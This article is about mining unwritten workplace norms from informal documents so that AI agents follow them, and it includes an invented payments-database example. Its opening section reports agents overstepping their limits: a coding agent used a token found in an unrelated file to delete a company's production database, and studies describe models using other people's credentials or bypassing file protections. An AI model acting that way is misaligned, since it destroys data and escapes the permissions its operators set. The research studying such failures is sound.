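# Extracting Unwritten Operational Rules from Informal Text to Constrain AI Agents

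## Organizational norms, the documents that hold them, and AI agents

Every organization has unwritten rules that its members follow. Employees learn them by watching colleagues or by being corrected after a mistake. An AI agent, here meaning a language model that uses tools to do things such as run commands, edit files or send messages, has to work mostly from the text it is given. Traces of the unwritten rules survive in texts that organizations write for other purposes, such as incident reports, operating procedures and logs of past work. Several areas of research are relevant to whether anyone can recover the rules from these traces and make an agent follow them: the sociology of knowledge, the automatic analysis of policies and requirements, and experiments on agents from 2025 and 2026.

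On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings and customers. The agent was Cursor, a programming assistant, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes the sequence of events. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The deletion required an API token, a string that works as a password between programs, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains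 and did not know it could also delete production data. With one command, the agent deleted the database and the backups that Railway stored in the same volume in nine seconds.

The loss was temporary. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that the founder confirmed the following Monday that the data was back. Crane had written that Railway offered no way to limit a token's permissions. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reported Railway's position that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Both accounts agree that a token left in a file could do far more than the job it was created for.

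When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed rules it had violated. It quoted two, one against guessing and one against destructive commands in git, the version-control system, unless the user asks for them. A model writes such an explanation after the event and on request, so it is poor evidence of why the agent acted. It does give some idea of the agent's instructions, and neither quoted rule mentions credentials. The rule that would have stopped the deletion earliest is that engineers should not use a password or token they happen to find, but should work with the access they were given for the task and ask if it fails. Most engineers would recognise this rule, but Crane's account never quotes it.

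The same model had done something similar before its release, according to Anthropic's system card, the testing report that a developer publishes with a model. An employee asked Claude Opus 4.6 to open a pull request (a proposed change to code) on GitHub, where the model was not logged in. It searched an internal system, found a token it knew belonged to another user, and used it.

Later models also do this, but rarely. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions midway and had a second model continue in the user's role. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to open a pull request, the agent's own credential fails, and a named colleague's valid credential is in a nearby file. Each of the three models tested used the colleague's credential in between 1 and 6 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro most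 often. In the main experiments of *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), agents saw a planted administrator credential in 106 trials and used it in 24, all with small models (Qwen3.5-9B or Gemma-4-12B). In 18 of those 24, the database had blocked the agent from changing the structure of its tables, and the agent then looked through the production data, came across the credential and made the change as superuser. Both studies planted the credential, so neither measures how often this happens in ordinary work.

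### Norms and tacit norms

A norm is a rule that an organization expects its members to follow, whether or not anyone has written it down. The three basic kinds are obligations (what someone must do), prohibitions (what they must not do), and permissions (what they may do). The practice around credentials contains all three: engineers may use the access they received for a task, must not use other people's, and must ask when their own fails. Permissions are easy to forget because nobody gets into trouble over them, but an agent given only the prohibitions will tend to decline or abandon work that its users would have welcomed, a failure known as over-refusal.

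A usable norm also needs limits. Its scope is what it governs, such as all credentials or only those that give access to production systems. Its condition is the circumstance that triggers it, such as a failed login. An exception is a case where the norm does not apply. For example, a company might keep a shared emergency account that any engineer on duty may use during an outage.

A tacit norm is a norm that people follow or enforce but that no document states as a rule. A document can still contain plenty of evidence for such a norm. Some norms fall between tacit and stated. In another of the cases in Anthropic's system card, the model misused a feature of an internal tool by setting a configuration variable whose name included DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED. An engineer had put the prohibition in the variable's name, so anyone about to break it would have to type it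 out.

Studies of AI agents at work repeatedly encounter tacit norms. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes an agent that treated an executive as a front-line responder, apparently because the executive was present in the organization, and it stresses that technical access to information does not amount to social permission to share it. Participants in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of software engineering agents, reported that the reasons for designs, old constraints and project conventions often stayed in developers' heads. One of them normally asks a colleague why a piece of code looks the way it does, "but the model has no way to ask". Some teams had made asking possible by configuring their agents to pause when they lacked necessary knowledge, but this helps only if the agent notices the gap. In the case that *PRAXIS* (2026) analyses, nothing in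 the code an agent could see suggested that there was more to find out. The agent missed an undocumented agreement between software components and submitted a tidy, confident implementation that failed every test.

### Rules nobody wrote and knowledge nobody can put into words

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His examples included recognising a face. Such knowledge is hard to extract from text, but much of what people call tacit in organizations is very different.

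In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone put in the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language or the understanding that lets a cyclist get through traffic. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, Collins called the relational kind "tacit for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear, which he calls "mismatched saliences". He holds that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, the relational kind quite easily, but he sees no way to do this for collective knowledge with current science.

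The rule about found credentials is relational knowledge. Any engineer could state it in a sentence, but few ever have reason to. After an incident, a handover or a complaint, someone may write down all or part of the rule, and an extraction method can use that text. An interviewer can also ask for the rule directly. By contrast, when an operator senses from the shape of a graph that a server is about to fail, the ticket will read "looked wrong, restarted it", and no analysis can recover the skill from those words. Relational knowledge is therefore the only one of Collins's three kinds that one can generally expect to recover from documents.

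But Collins argues that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together. In his example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the work, but judging whether a loaf is good enough remains collective knowledge. Workplace norms are mixed in the same way. The rule "Ask before using someone else's access" is easy to write down, but knowing which emergencies are bad enough to excuse not asking is much harder. A method that recovers the rule may recover none of that judgment.

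Language models complicate Collins's pessimism about collective tacit knowledge. They learned the rules of English from text, although no grammar book states them all, so some collective knowledge can evidently be learned from writing. But the model holds this knowledge as a disposition. An organization wants rules it can read, correct and give to another program to enforce, and a disposition allows none of these.

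### Four kinds of document, and what their readers already know

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, argue that organizations write down what to do in the intended case but leave out the cases in which doing it went wrong. Their example is a customer-service policy of showing empathy to upset customers before discussing a solution. The policy omits the customer who wanted a refund figure and got angrier with each expression of sympathy. They draw on older fieldwork, including Julian Orr's ethnography of copier technicians, who remembered difficult cases by telling each other "war stories" that the official documentation did not contain. Such omissions did limited harm when only people read the documents. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) observes that decades of knowledge management research assumed a reader who could cope with ambiguous and incomplete documents, using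 judgement that comes from working among others.

A runbook is a written procedure for operating or repairing a system. The engineers who run the system write it for the colleague on duty when something breaks, so it is short and made of commands. It tends to leave out the reasons for each step, the people to notify, and the days when a step would be a bad idea, which colleagues knew when the runbook was written but may not know now.

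A postmortem is a written account of an incident, its causes and the follow-up work. The team that dealt with the incident usually writes it for colleagues and managers, and sometimes for customers. Railway's report on an attack in October 2026, by Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, is a public example. Its headings cover the timeline, the attackers' entry points, the impact on customers, containment and recovery, and next steps, in that order. A story told this way, ending with repairs, conveys norms indirectly. A sentence like "nobody had checked the backup" makes sense only to a reader who already believes that somebody should have, so the author doesn't need to state the rule.

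Decision records are short documents that state a technical or organizational choice, the reasons for it and its current status. The people who made the choice write them for whoever maintains the system later. Without them, a project relies more heavily on its oral history, which *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) notes as a general effect of losing design intent. A decision record seldom lists the everyday habits that the choice makes necessary or pointless, because everyone present when the choice was made could work those out.

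The instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, is the newest of the four and the only one written for a machine. It is a text file that the software loads into an agent's context when the agent starts work. Developers write it, and the teams in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* used project rules and similar files to record recurring pitfalls, old constraints and conventions. It omits any knowledge that its author did not realise the agent lacked. This is another case of Collins's mismatched saliences, and the agent is in a worse position than a human listener.

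### How a rule reaches an agent

An organization can give an agent a rule as an instruction, which is text in the model's context that the model may or may not follow. It can also build an enforced check, which is code outside the model that allows or blocks an action before it happens, whatever the model has generated. The rules that the PocketOS agent quoted back were instructions. Crane concluded, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which analyses the incident from an insurer's point of view, gives it a control score of zero for a similar reason. Instructions reportedly existed, but no technical barrier stood between the agent and the production data.

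A token that worked only for web domains would have been an enforced check, because Railway's servers would have rejected the deletion. Abdelwahab reports that Railway instead made deletions through the API reversible for 48 hours, which limits the damage from a mistaken deletion but doesn't prevent it.

The norm about found credentials is awkward to enforce directly. The deletion request carried a valid token, so Railway's system handled it as it would have handled a request from a developer's script. A server can check what a token permits, but not whether anyone gave it to the agent for this purpose. The organization must therefore either state the norm as an instruction or approximate it with narrower tokens and files that the agent cannot open. Instructions work, but unevenly. A written prohibition stopped two of the three models Lim and Neo tested from bypassing file protections, but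 the third still bypassed them.

Before any of this, someone has to find the rule. Norm mining is the inference of norms by computer, from texts or from records of behaviour. It yields candidate rules, which nobody has yet verified, and each of them should carry its provenance, the link back to the passage or record that supports it. Precision is the share of extracted rules that are correct. Recall is the share of real rules that the method extracted. Suppose that a company has 40 real rules and a method proposes 30 candidates, of which 24 each match a different real rule:

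precision = 24 / 30 = 80%

recall = 24 / 40 = 60%

Once enforced, the six false candidates may delay legitimate work. Without the 16 missing rules, the agent can still do the kind of thing that happened at PocketOS. The number of missing rules is also hard to compute for tacit norms, since nobody has a list of the 40.

### An invented example: the payments database

The following case is invented, and the later sections return to it. A company keeps its customers' payments in a database. One server, the primary, accepts every new payment. A second server, the replica, copies the primary and takes over when the primary goes down. The company wants an agent to take on some of the night-time operations work, and it has four sources on restarting the primary:

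- A runbook from 2023 contains the line "If queries hang for more than five minutes, restart the primary."
- A postmortem from 2024 describes a restart during month-end close, the days when the finance department finalises the accounts. The replica was lagging behind the primary, and the company lost six minutes of payments. The postmortem also mentions that nobody had told finance.
- A decision record from 2025 moves payments to a new cluster, a group of servers on which a restart loses no writes.
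- A ticket log lists 15 restarts. In 14 of them, someone sent finance a message first.

Operators told finance before 14 of 15 restarts, although none of these sources contains an instruction to do so. An agent given only the runbook will wait five minutes and then restart the primary on any day of the month, without telling anyone.

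## Extracting rules that a text states

The runbook is the only one of the payments company's four sources that contains an instruction, which is to restart the primary if queries hang for more than five minutes. Turning a sentence like that into a rule a program can use seems easier than inferring an unwritten rule, but it is worth measuring because both tasks require recording who must do what and when. Mistakes in recording written rules will also occur with unwritten ones. Accuracy on stated rules is therefore a rough ceiling for accuracy on unwritten ones. It is only rough because a long record of behaviour, such as the history of a code repository, can sometimes settle a point that a sentence leaves open.

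Extracting stated rules takes four steps. The first is to find the sentences that state a norm, and the second is to classify each as an obligation, a prohibition or a permission. The third is to identify the details of each rule: who does what to whom, under what condition, by when, and with what exceptions. The fourth is to follow cross-references to other passages that complete or limit the rule.

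### Finding the sentences

Norms in formal English tend to come with modal verbs such as "must", "shall" and "may". In *Extracting Normative Relationships from Business Contracts*, Gao and Singh (2014) used a program that kept only the sentences containing a modal verb or a typical contract verb such as "warrant" or "agree". They checked the filter by hand on one contract, where 63 of the 66 sentences that expressed norms contained one of these verbs. One of the three exceptions was "The Customer is then responsible for all disposing cost of unacceptable materials."

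*Automated Extraction of Security Policies from Natural-Language Software Documents* (Xiao, Paradkar and colleagues, 2012) describes Text2Policy, a system that relies more on grammar. It searches software requirements for access-control rules, which specify who may do what to which data. A parser splits each sentence into subject, verb group and object, and the program compares the result with a set of patterns, such as a modal verb in the main verb group. The researchers tested it on 927 sentences from use cases, which are step-by-step descriptions of how people use a system. Of these sentences, 141 stated access rules, and Text2Policy found them with a precision of 88.7% and a recall of 89.4%. One false alarm was a sentence about setting passwords, which matched a pattern because it described the characters that some instructions "can contain". Before the test, the researchers had edited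 part of the text by hand, removing symbols and splitting long sentences.

Neither method suits a runbook. "Restart the primary" is an imperative. Gao and Singh's filter would discard it because it has no modal verb, and Text2Policy's patterns would probably miss it because it has no grammatical subject.

### Obligation, prohibition or permission

Gao and Singh used six types of norm, because contracts do more than require, forbid and permit. They labelled 868 sentences from manufacturing contracts by hand and trained a statistical classifier on features such as the modal verb, whether there is a negation, and whether the main verb describes a physical act ("deliver") or a social one ("terminate"). They tested it by ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the sentences, testing on the remaining tenth, and repeating this until they had tested on every tenth.

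| Type | Meaning | Sentences | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical commitment | a promise to bring something about; an obligation | 223 | 87% | 80% |
| Dialectical commitment | a claim that something is true, such as that the seller owns the goods | 226 | 75% | 79% |
| Authorization | a permission to act | 146 | 67% | 69% |
| Power | a right to change the norms themselves, for example by cancelling an order | 146 | 74% | 78% |
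| Prohibition | something a party must not do | 85 | 64% | 68% |
| Sanction | what a party faces for breaking another norm | 12 | 43% | 25% |
| Not a norm | | 30 | 58% | 47% |

The classifier averaged 75% precision and 74% recall. Among the common types, it did worst on prohibitions, which matter for constraining an agent. It missed about a third of them, and about a third of the sentences it labelled as prohibitions were something else. On 99 new sentences, average precision rose to 86% and recall to 83%, but 87 of those sentences were commitments and only three were prohibitions. All of these sentences had passed the signal-word filter, so the recall figures don't count norms that the filter had removed.

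A list of keywords is not enough, because a word like "may" can express different kinds of rule. In one of Gao and Singh's contracts, a company "may" take possession of ingredients held at a bottling plant, which is an authorization, and "may" terminate the contract, which is a power. The distinction would matter for an agent too, because permission to restart a server does not include the power to excuse people from telling finance about the restart.

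### Filling the slots

In Gao and Singh's structure, a norm has a type, a subject (the party it binds or entitles), an object (the party the subject is accountable to), an antecedent (the condition that brings it into force) and a consequent (what satisfies it). One of their examples is "Motorola shall have the right to approve such changes if customer approval is required." The type is a power and the subject is Motorola. The object is empty because the sentence does not mention the other party, although a reader can usually identify it from the rest of the contract. The antecedent is "customer approval is required", and the consequent is Motorola's right to approve the changes.

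The program used simple rules of thumb to fill these slots. The grammatical subject becomes the subject of the norm, a clause that starts with "if" or "unless" becomes the antecedent, and the main clause becomes the consequent. If there is no such clause, the program sets the antecedent to "true", meaning that the norm always applies. Of 50 antecedents that it extracted, 49 were correct, but 788 of the 838 norms had no condition, so a program that never looked for conditions would have been right 94% of the time. In runbooks, most norms tend to have conditions, since most steps respond to a symptom.

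Text2Policy had slots for a rule's subject, action, and resource, and for whether the rule permits or denies the action. Xiao and colleagues found that it filled them correctly for 208 of 241 sentences, or 86.3%. It had no slot for a condition. One sentence in their material lets conference reviewers read a paper's scores if they have already submitted their own review. Without the condition, the rule lets reviewers read the scores even if they haven't submitted a review.

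Later work improved the slots that already existed. *Automated extraction of attributes from natural language attribute-based access control (ABAC) Policies* (2019) used deep learning to extract the attributes of users and resources. It reported its results as F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average F1 was 0.96 for subject attributes and 0.91 for object attributes. These scores are high, but they mostly measure how well who and what a rule covers can be extracted, rather than when it applies.

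### Cross-references and exceptions

A legal text scatters a single rule over several paragraphs. In *Analyzing Regulatory Rules for Privacy and Security Requirements*, Breaux and Antón (2008) developed a method for reassembling such rules by hand and applied it to the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the American law on health information. Two people working together spent about 26 hours extracting rules from its 55 pages and another 29 working out which rules take priority over others. They extracted 300 rules, 1,894 constraints and 58 exceptions. They had no independent answer key, so the study has no precision or recall figures. The closest substitute is the share of the final rules that they found in their initial passes, which was 90.3%. They found the rest only after learning to recognise more phrasings.

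In one of their examples, a patient asks a hospital to restrict what it discloses. The hospital does not have to agree, but if it does, it may not make the restricted disclosures. The paragraph describes some of these only as disclosures permitted under another section, without naming the recipients. An engineer has to look up that section to learn that it covers relatives, close friends and anyone else the patient has identified, and then copy its conditions into the prohibition. As an exception to the prohibition, if the patient needs emergency treatment and the information is necessary for it, the hospital may use the information or pass it to whoever is providing the treatment.

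Breaux and Antón recorded such exceptions in a separate table that shows which rule takes precedence when two apply. Because one exception can affect many rules, the 58 exceptions produced more than 12,000 priorities between pairs of rules. They advise engineers to extract the rules from the whole text first and follow cross-references on a second pass, because during the first pass a reference may point to constraints that have not been extracted yet.

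Even the word "and" was ambiguous. The Privacy Rule lists eight types of information that an organization may disclose in certain circumstances, and joins them with "and". A programmer has one case to handle if that means all eight together, but 2⁸ − 1 = 255 cases if it means any selection of one or more. Nothing in the list itself favours the second interpretation, but another part of the regulation does, because it requires organizations to disclose only the minimum necessary.

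Some conditions are hard to use even after a perfect extraction. Breaux and Antón found that 626 of the 1,894 constraints, about a third, needed further engineering before software could test them, even though lawyers had drafted the text with great care. Many depend on somebody's judgement, such as whether a disclosure would reduce a threat to someone's safety.

### What language models changed

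The older methods needed hand-written patterns or hundreds of labelled sentences. A language model needs a prompt. In *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT*, Haque and Singh (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo definitions of four norm types and the slots from Gao and Singh's structure, followed by one contract clause at a time. They used 150 clauses, 100 of them random and 50 chosen for their difficult logic. Spelling out the direction of each norm (a subject commits *to* an object, but an object prohibits a subject) reduced the number of cases where the model swapped the parties. The study is qualitative and has no precision or recall, but it describes the errors well:

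- **Wrong type.** A clause said that a party "may" end an agreement after a change of control. The model extracted the permission and then added an obligation to end it.
- **Lost details.** From a clause with an end date and a 30-day notice period, the model extracted three norms. None of them contained the date or the 30 days.
- **Invented content.** The model expanded the abbreviation VS to "Vendor Services". The company's name was VirtualScopics.
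- **Broken conjunctions.** The acquirer of a company had to meet two conditions, joined by "and". The model made one of them the condition and the other the outcome.
- **Empty slots.** Sometimes an empty condition is correct, because the norm always applies. In other cases the model had simply missed the condition.

The model's extraction of the VS clause contains a worse error than the invented name. The contract forbids VS to refer an opportunity to another provider *unless* a company called PPD declines it, but the model listed "PPD declines" as the condition that triggers the prohibition. Taken literally, the extracted rule forbids the referral when the contract allows it.

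Human readers also make mistakes. Haque and Singh present an extraction as fully correct even though it labels a company's right to terminate an agreement as an authorization, and by their own definitions termination is usually a power.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and later systems constrain the output more tightly. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) has a model fill in a form for each rule, with fields for the scope (actor, kind of data and context), hazard, conditions, exceptions, requirement, severity, evidence that would show compliance, and provenance. The pipeline splits a policy document into passages, optionally filters them for likely norms, and passes them to the model. A second model call looks for gaps and contradictions, a third repairs them with as few edits as possible, and the program then merges duplicates. Whole paragraphs worked better than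 single sentences, which lost the qualifiers in neighbouring sentences.

Datla and colleagues ran this pipeline on parts of the EU AI Act, a risk framework from the American standards agency NIST, the HIPAA Privacy Rule and Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, and obtained 427 distinct rules. The F1 for locating the right passages, measured against human answer keys, was between 0.75 and 0.84. The pipeline produced rules for between 55% (AI Act) and 76% (HIPAA) of the passages in the keys. The AI Act figures are hard to reconcile, because a recall of 55% limits F1 to at most 0.71, but the reported value is 0.79. The contents of the rules' fields matched the keys much less well, with an average similarity of 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's abstract describes the rules as closely matching human baselines, which is fair for the passages but hard to defend for the fields.

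The average also doesn't show how much similarity varies between fields. In a separate test with GPT-5 mini as the extractor and the repair step on, similarity was 0.93 for exceptions but only 0.43 for conditions. Exceptions probably scored well because most rules have none, so the model and the annotators both left the field empty. Datla and colleagues list recurring failures, including nested exceptions, conditions that fall outside the passage, and a tendency to blur "may", "should" and "shall".

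Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, suggest that comparison with an answer key can overstate errors. They had an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, fill in a template for each of 714 sentences from public requirements documents. Only 44.5% of the outputs matched the answer key exactly. They then marked each output against its source sentence, with some help from a language model and without seeing which system had produced it. They judged 95.7% of the outputs faithful, meaning that they had at most a minor flaw, and 77.0% had no flaw. On the 54 sentences from a conference-management system, fewer than a third of the outputs matched the key, yet all were faithful. Many of the differences were matters of convention, such as whether to write "appointment detail" or "appointment details". Some of the low field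 scores in Datla and colleagues' evaluation may have similar causes, although their similarity measure was less strict than an exact match.

However, the 95.7% was measured under favourable conditions. All 714 sentences were already known to state a policy, so the model did not have to find them, and 585 came from two versions of the requirements for one health-record system. Of the 31 outputs with real errors, 18 turned a permission or duty into a statement of fact about what the system contains, seven gave an obligation the wrong trigger, and four dropped a condition.

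Habib and colleagues also found a way to catch such errors with fairly little human review. A fixed template turns each extracted rule back into an English sentence, and a separate model call judges whether the source sentence states that rule. This check and five simple automatic ones sent 10.5% of the sentences to a human reviewer and caught 26 of the 31 errors.

Scores are lower when the rule has to run as code. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) counted a rule as correct only if its code compiled, met style checks and passed tests of what it should allow and refuse. On 372 statements, a single prompt succeeded 15.3% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a pipeline that filled in the slots first. Some of the errors they describe are misreadings, in which models drop a qualifier such as "for their team" or turn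 "the assigned nurse" into any nurse.

### One sentence, two readings

Suppose that someone at the payments company finally writes down the habit of telling finance:

> Operators should normally tell finance before restarting the primary, except at night, unless month-end close is under way.

"Should" may express a duty or a recommendation. Text2Policy treats "should not" as an outright denial, while Habib and colleagues' template records "should" separately from "must". "Normally" may only introduce the exceptions that follow, or it may allow for unlisted ones too. "Unless month-end close is under way" may limit the exception for nights or be a second exception to the whole rule.

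A strict reader takes the sentence as a duty with a complete list of exceptions and attaches "unless" to "except at night", so operators must tell finance if it is daytime *or* month-end close. A looser reader takes it as a recommendation and attaches "unless" to the main clause, so the recommendation applies only during the daytime *and not* during month-end close.

| When the restart happens | Strict reading | Looser reading |
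|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | must tell finance | should tell finance, unless there is a good reason not to |
| Ordinary night | need not | need not |
| Daytime, month-end close | must tell finance | need not |
| Night, month-end close | must tell finance | need not |

The strict reading makes sense if finance works late during close and a restart could spoil the night's work. The looser reading makes sense if someone from finance is in the operations chat during close and sees every restart anyway. An employee would know which is true. The 2024 postmortem supports the strict reading, since the missing message it describes was a problem during close, but a program that extracts rules one sentence at a time won't have the postmortem as context. If two careful annotators chose different readings, an exact-match score would count one of them as wrong.

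### What informal text leaves out

Contracts, regulations and requirements are among the tidiest texts an organization has, but even moderate untidiness seems to make extraction less accurate. According to Habib and colleagues, the earlier system Code4Policy had a reported F1 of 99% on policies written by a language model. When they ran Code4Policy's published prompt with their own model on real requirements documents, 83.9% of the outputs were faithful. The two measures are too different for the gap between them to be meaningful, but a lower score on real documents is expected.

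Emails and chat messages are even less formal. Singh (2014), in *Mining Social Relationships from Text*, reports results for a classifier run on 4,101 sentences from the emails of the energy company Enron. It identified commitments by the writer with 87% precision and 97% recall, and requests to others with 94% and 97%. But it recognised only about 2% of the 38 sentences showing that a commitment had been fulfilled. In chat messages from an IT department, precision for requests was 73%, and recall for cancelled commitments was 13%. The features included modal verbs and deadlines, which suit a sentence like "I will send it tomorrow" better than the "done" or "never mind" that people are more likely to write after finishing or dropping a task.

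Informal writers also leave out names their readers can infer. In *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)*, Wessner, Meuser and colleagues (2026) tested how well models translate users' requests into network access policies. The best models reached up to 96.9% accuracy in small networks, but some fell below 20% as the networks grew, probably because many more machines and groups in a large network could fit the same vague description.

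Habib and colleagues counted a guess at the missing actor in a passive sentence as a minor flaw, which is reasonable for their documents, but in operations work it can be serious. If a note reads "finance to be informed" and the agent assumes that the duty manager will do it, while the duty manager assumes that the agent will, nobody informs finance.

The runbook line fills the slots for the action and the condition, but not those for who restarts the primary, whom they should tell and when they should hold off. An extractor that returned this line would be fully faithful to the text, yet its rule would be no safer for an agent to follow than the runbook itself. The postmortem mentions that nobody had told finance, but that remark has no modal verb, no condition and no actor except "nobody", so Gao and Singh's filter would discard it before the program filled any slots.

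## Inferring the broken rule from an account of a failure

According to the payments company's 2024 postmortem, nobody had told finance about the restart. Most readers will conclude that somebody should have. Kayser and Nouioua's *About Norms and Causes* (2004) proposes a systematic way to draw such conclusions. It starts from the observation that texts almost never state the norms of a field, because readers already know them. Stories are more likely to describe how events departed from the norm. When someone asks why an abnormal event happened, the answer people accept tends to identify a norm somebody broke.

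They illustrate this with an example from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Someone lights a cigarette and there is an explosion. At home, a sensible explanation is that gas was leaking, while in an oil refinery it is that smoking in such places causes explosions. Both explosions needed a flame and something flammable in the air, but people name whichever of the two was out of place.

### A formula for the broken norm

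Most accidents involve several departures from the norm, so Kayser and Nouioua needed a way to pick out the one that explains the rest. They worked with short reports that French drivers write for their insurers after collisions. A breach of the norm that drivers must keep control of their vehicles could explain nearly all of these accidents, but it is often the wrong explanation. One driver hit a parked car after swerving to avoid a child who had rushed into the street. The driver was obeying the more important norm of avoiding harm to people. The child's behaviour better explains the accident, so the norm to extract is that people must not rush into the road.

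The departure that explains the accident is called the basic anomaly. Its main form is:

must-do(p, x, t) and able-to-do(p, x, t) and not holds(p, x, t + 1) → basic anomaly

A basic anomaly can take two forms. In the first, a driver had a duty to do something and was able to do it, but had not done it at the next moment. The second covers outside factors that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, such as oil on the road. If an earlier anomaly made it impossible for a driver to fulfil a duty, the failure is only a derived anomaly. Nouioua and Nicolas, in *Using Answer Set Programming in an Inference-Based approach to Natural Language Semantics*, give the example of an accident report in which a car loses control while overtaking, hits the guardrail and crosses into the path of the report writer's car, which then hits both the other car and the guardrail. The writer also failed to stop and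 to keep control, but could do neither, so the basic anomaly is the other driver's loss of control. The analysis ends there because the report doesn't explain how the other driver lost control.

Kayser and Nouioua use "norm" to mean common practice, or what people expect to happen, rather than an ideal. They connect norms to duties with a rule that people normally do what they must. The reverse doesn't follow, because people also regularly do many things they have no duty to do. The broken norm in an account of a failure may therefore be a habit that nobody would want to enforce.

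### The fire-engine collision

In one of the reports, the author stopped to let a fire engine through, and the car behind ran into the author's car. Call the author's car A and the other car B. The analysis uses three moments: the start (0), A stopping (1) and the collision (2). It leaves out the fire engine, which explains why A stopped but not why B hit A. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. B was behind A at moment 2. Cars usually stay in order, so B was probably behind A at moment 1 too.
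2. B ran into A at moment 2, so B had not stopped.
3. Drivers must keep control of their vehicles, and people normally do what they must. Nothing in the report contradicts this, so B was under control at moment 1.
4. When a car stops, the car following it must stop too, unless it is out of control. B therefore had to stop.
5. A car that is under control is able to stop. B was therefore able to stop.
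6. B had to stop and was able to, but did not. This is the basic anomaly, and the accident happened because B did not stop.

The researchers themselves wrote the norm in step 4, that following cars must stop. They read the reports, decided what had gone wrong in each and wrote down the norm behind each decision. The procedure identifies which of these norms was broken in this accident, but it doesn't derive new ones.

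Step 5 is the weakest because it assumes that B could have stopped. The report does not mention the distance between the cars or the state of the road. In later versions of the system, a driver can achieve something if a suitable action, such as braking, is available. Actions are treated as available unless a listed exception applies, so the system still presumes that the driver could have done better.

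### How far the car-crash work got

For the first paper, Kayser and Nouioua analysed 73 reports by hand, wrote 74 rules for the first two of the system's three layers, and carried out the derivations by hand. They expected to need a few hundred rules at worst. That is plausible for driving, although *Representing Knowledge about Norms* points out that driving norms go beyond those in the highway code.

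The number of rules did grow. Nouioua's *Norm Based Causal Reasoning in Textual Corpus* describes an intermediate version with 150 rules. Nouioua's later *Why did the accident happen?* reports an automated version with about 200, which found the expected basic and derived anomalies for all 60 reports in a sample, taking 6 to 30 seconds for each.

The score of 60 out of 60 shows that the rules fit those reports, but not that they would work on others, because the researchers had decided the right answers in advance and developed the rules on the same sample. The program also started from logical statements rather than from the French text, because the language-analysis step was unfinished. In *Une expérience de sémantique inférentielle*, Nouioua and Kayser explain that they kept a report only if an ordinary reader could tell what its writer considered the cause, and that they corrected spelling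 and verb tenses where necessary. They expected the system to perform worse on new reports, mainly because of unfamiliar words and phrasings, but thought the reasoning rules would hold up fairly well. These papers came before the project's journal article, Kayser and Nouioua (2009), *From the Description of an Accident to its Causes*, and none of them tests the reasoning on new reports.

Language models can now do much of the language analysis that held this project back. But using them still requires deciding which departure from the norm was the basic one. That is harder in an organization than on the road, because most readers know the same traffic rules.

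### Three rules from one postmortem

According to the payments postmortem, someone restarted the primary during month-end close while the replica was lagging. Nobody had told finance, and the company lost six minutes of payments. At least three candidate rules would explain what went wrong.

| Candidate rule | Would it have saved the payments? | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Do not restart the primary during month-end close. | Probably, if the replica had caught up by the end of close | Whether close mattered, or was just when the restart happened |
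| Do not restart the primary while the replica is behind. | Yes | How far behind is too far, and whether the operator could see the lag |
| Tell finance before restarting the primary. | Only if finance had asked for a delay | Whether this covers every restart or only those during close |

The formula requires a duty, an ability and a failure to act, but the postmortem describes only the failures. In the car-crash system, the duties came from rules the researchers had written, whereas here the duty has to be inferred. The operator's ability is also uncertain. If no screen showed the lag, the operator could not have checked it, and the basic anomaly may be that someone set up the replica without a way to monitor it. And if queries had been hanging for more than five minutes, the operator was following the runbook, much as the driver who swerved was following a norm.

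The postmortem's wording supports the rule about finance, although the cause of the loss points to the rule about the replica and a message to finance would not have saved any payments by itself. In *An NLP Approach to a Specific Type of Texts*, Estival and Gayral studied reports from the same French insurer, whose form has space for only about a paragraph. They argued that writers therefore mention only details that serve a purpose, and found that negation often marks a contrast between what should have happened and what did. The payments operator had failed to tell many people about the restart, but the postmortem mentions only finance, which suggests that finance should have been told.

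So there is good evidence for at least two of the rules, and they are compatible. The company may want all three. But we can't tell from the text alone which of them its staff treat as rules, or how widely each applies.

### Learning rules from the failures of AI agents

*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2027) applies a similar idea to coding agents. It starts with 642 documented failures from an earlier testing project, in which reviewers had marked one abnormal action in each trace (the record of what the agent did). It uses 461 of these traces, from 282 tasks, to produce rules and keeps 100 other tasks for testing.

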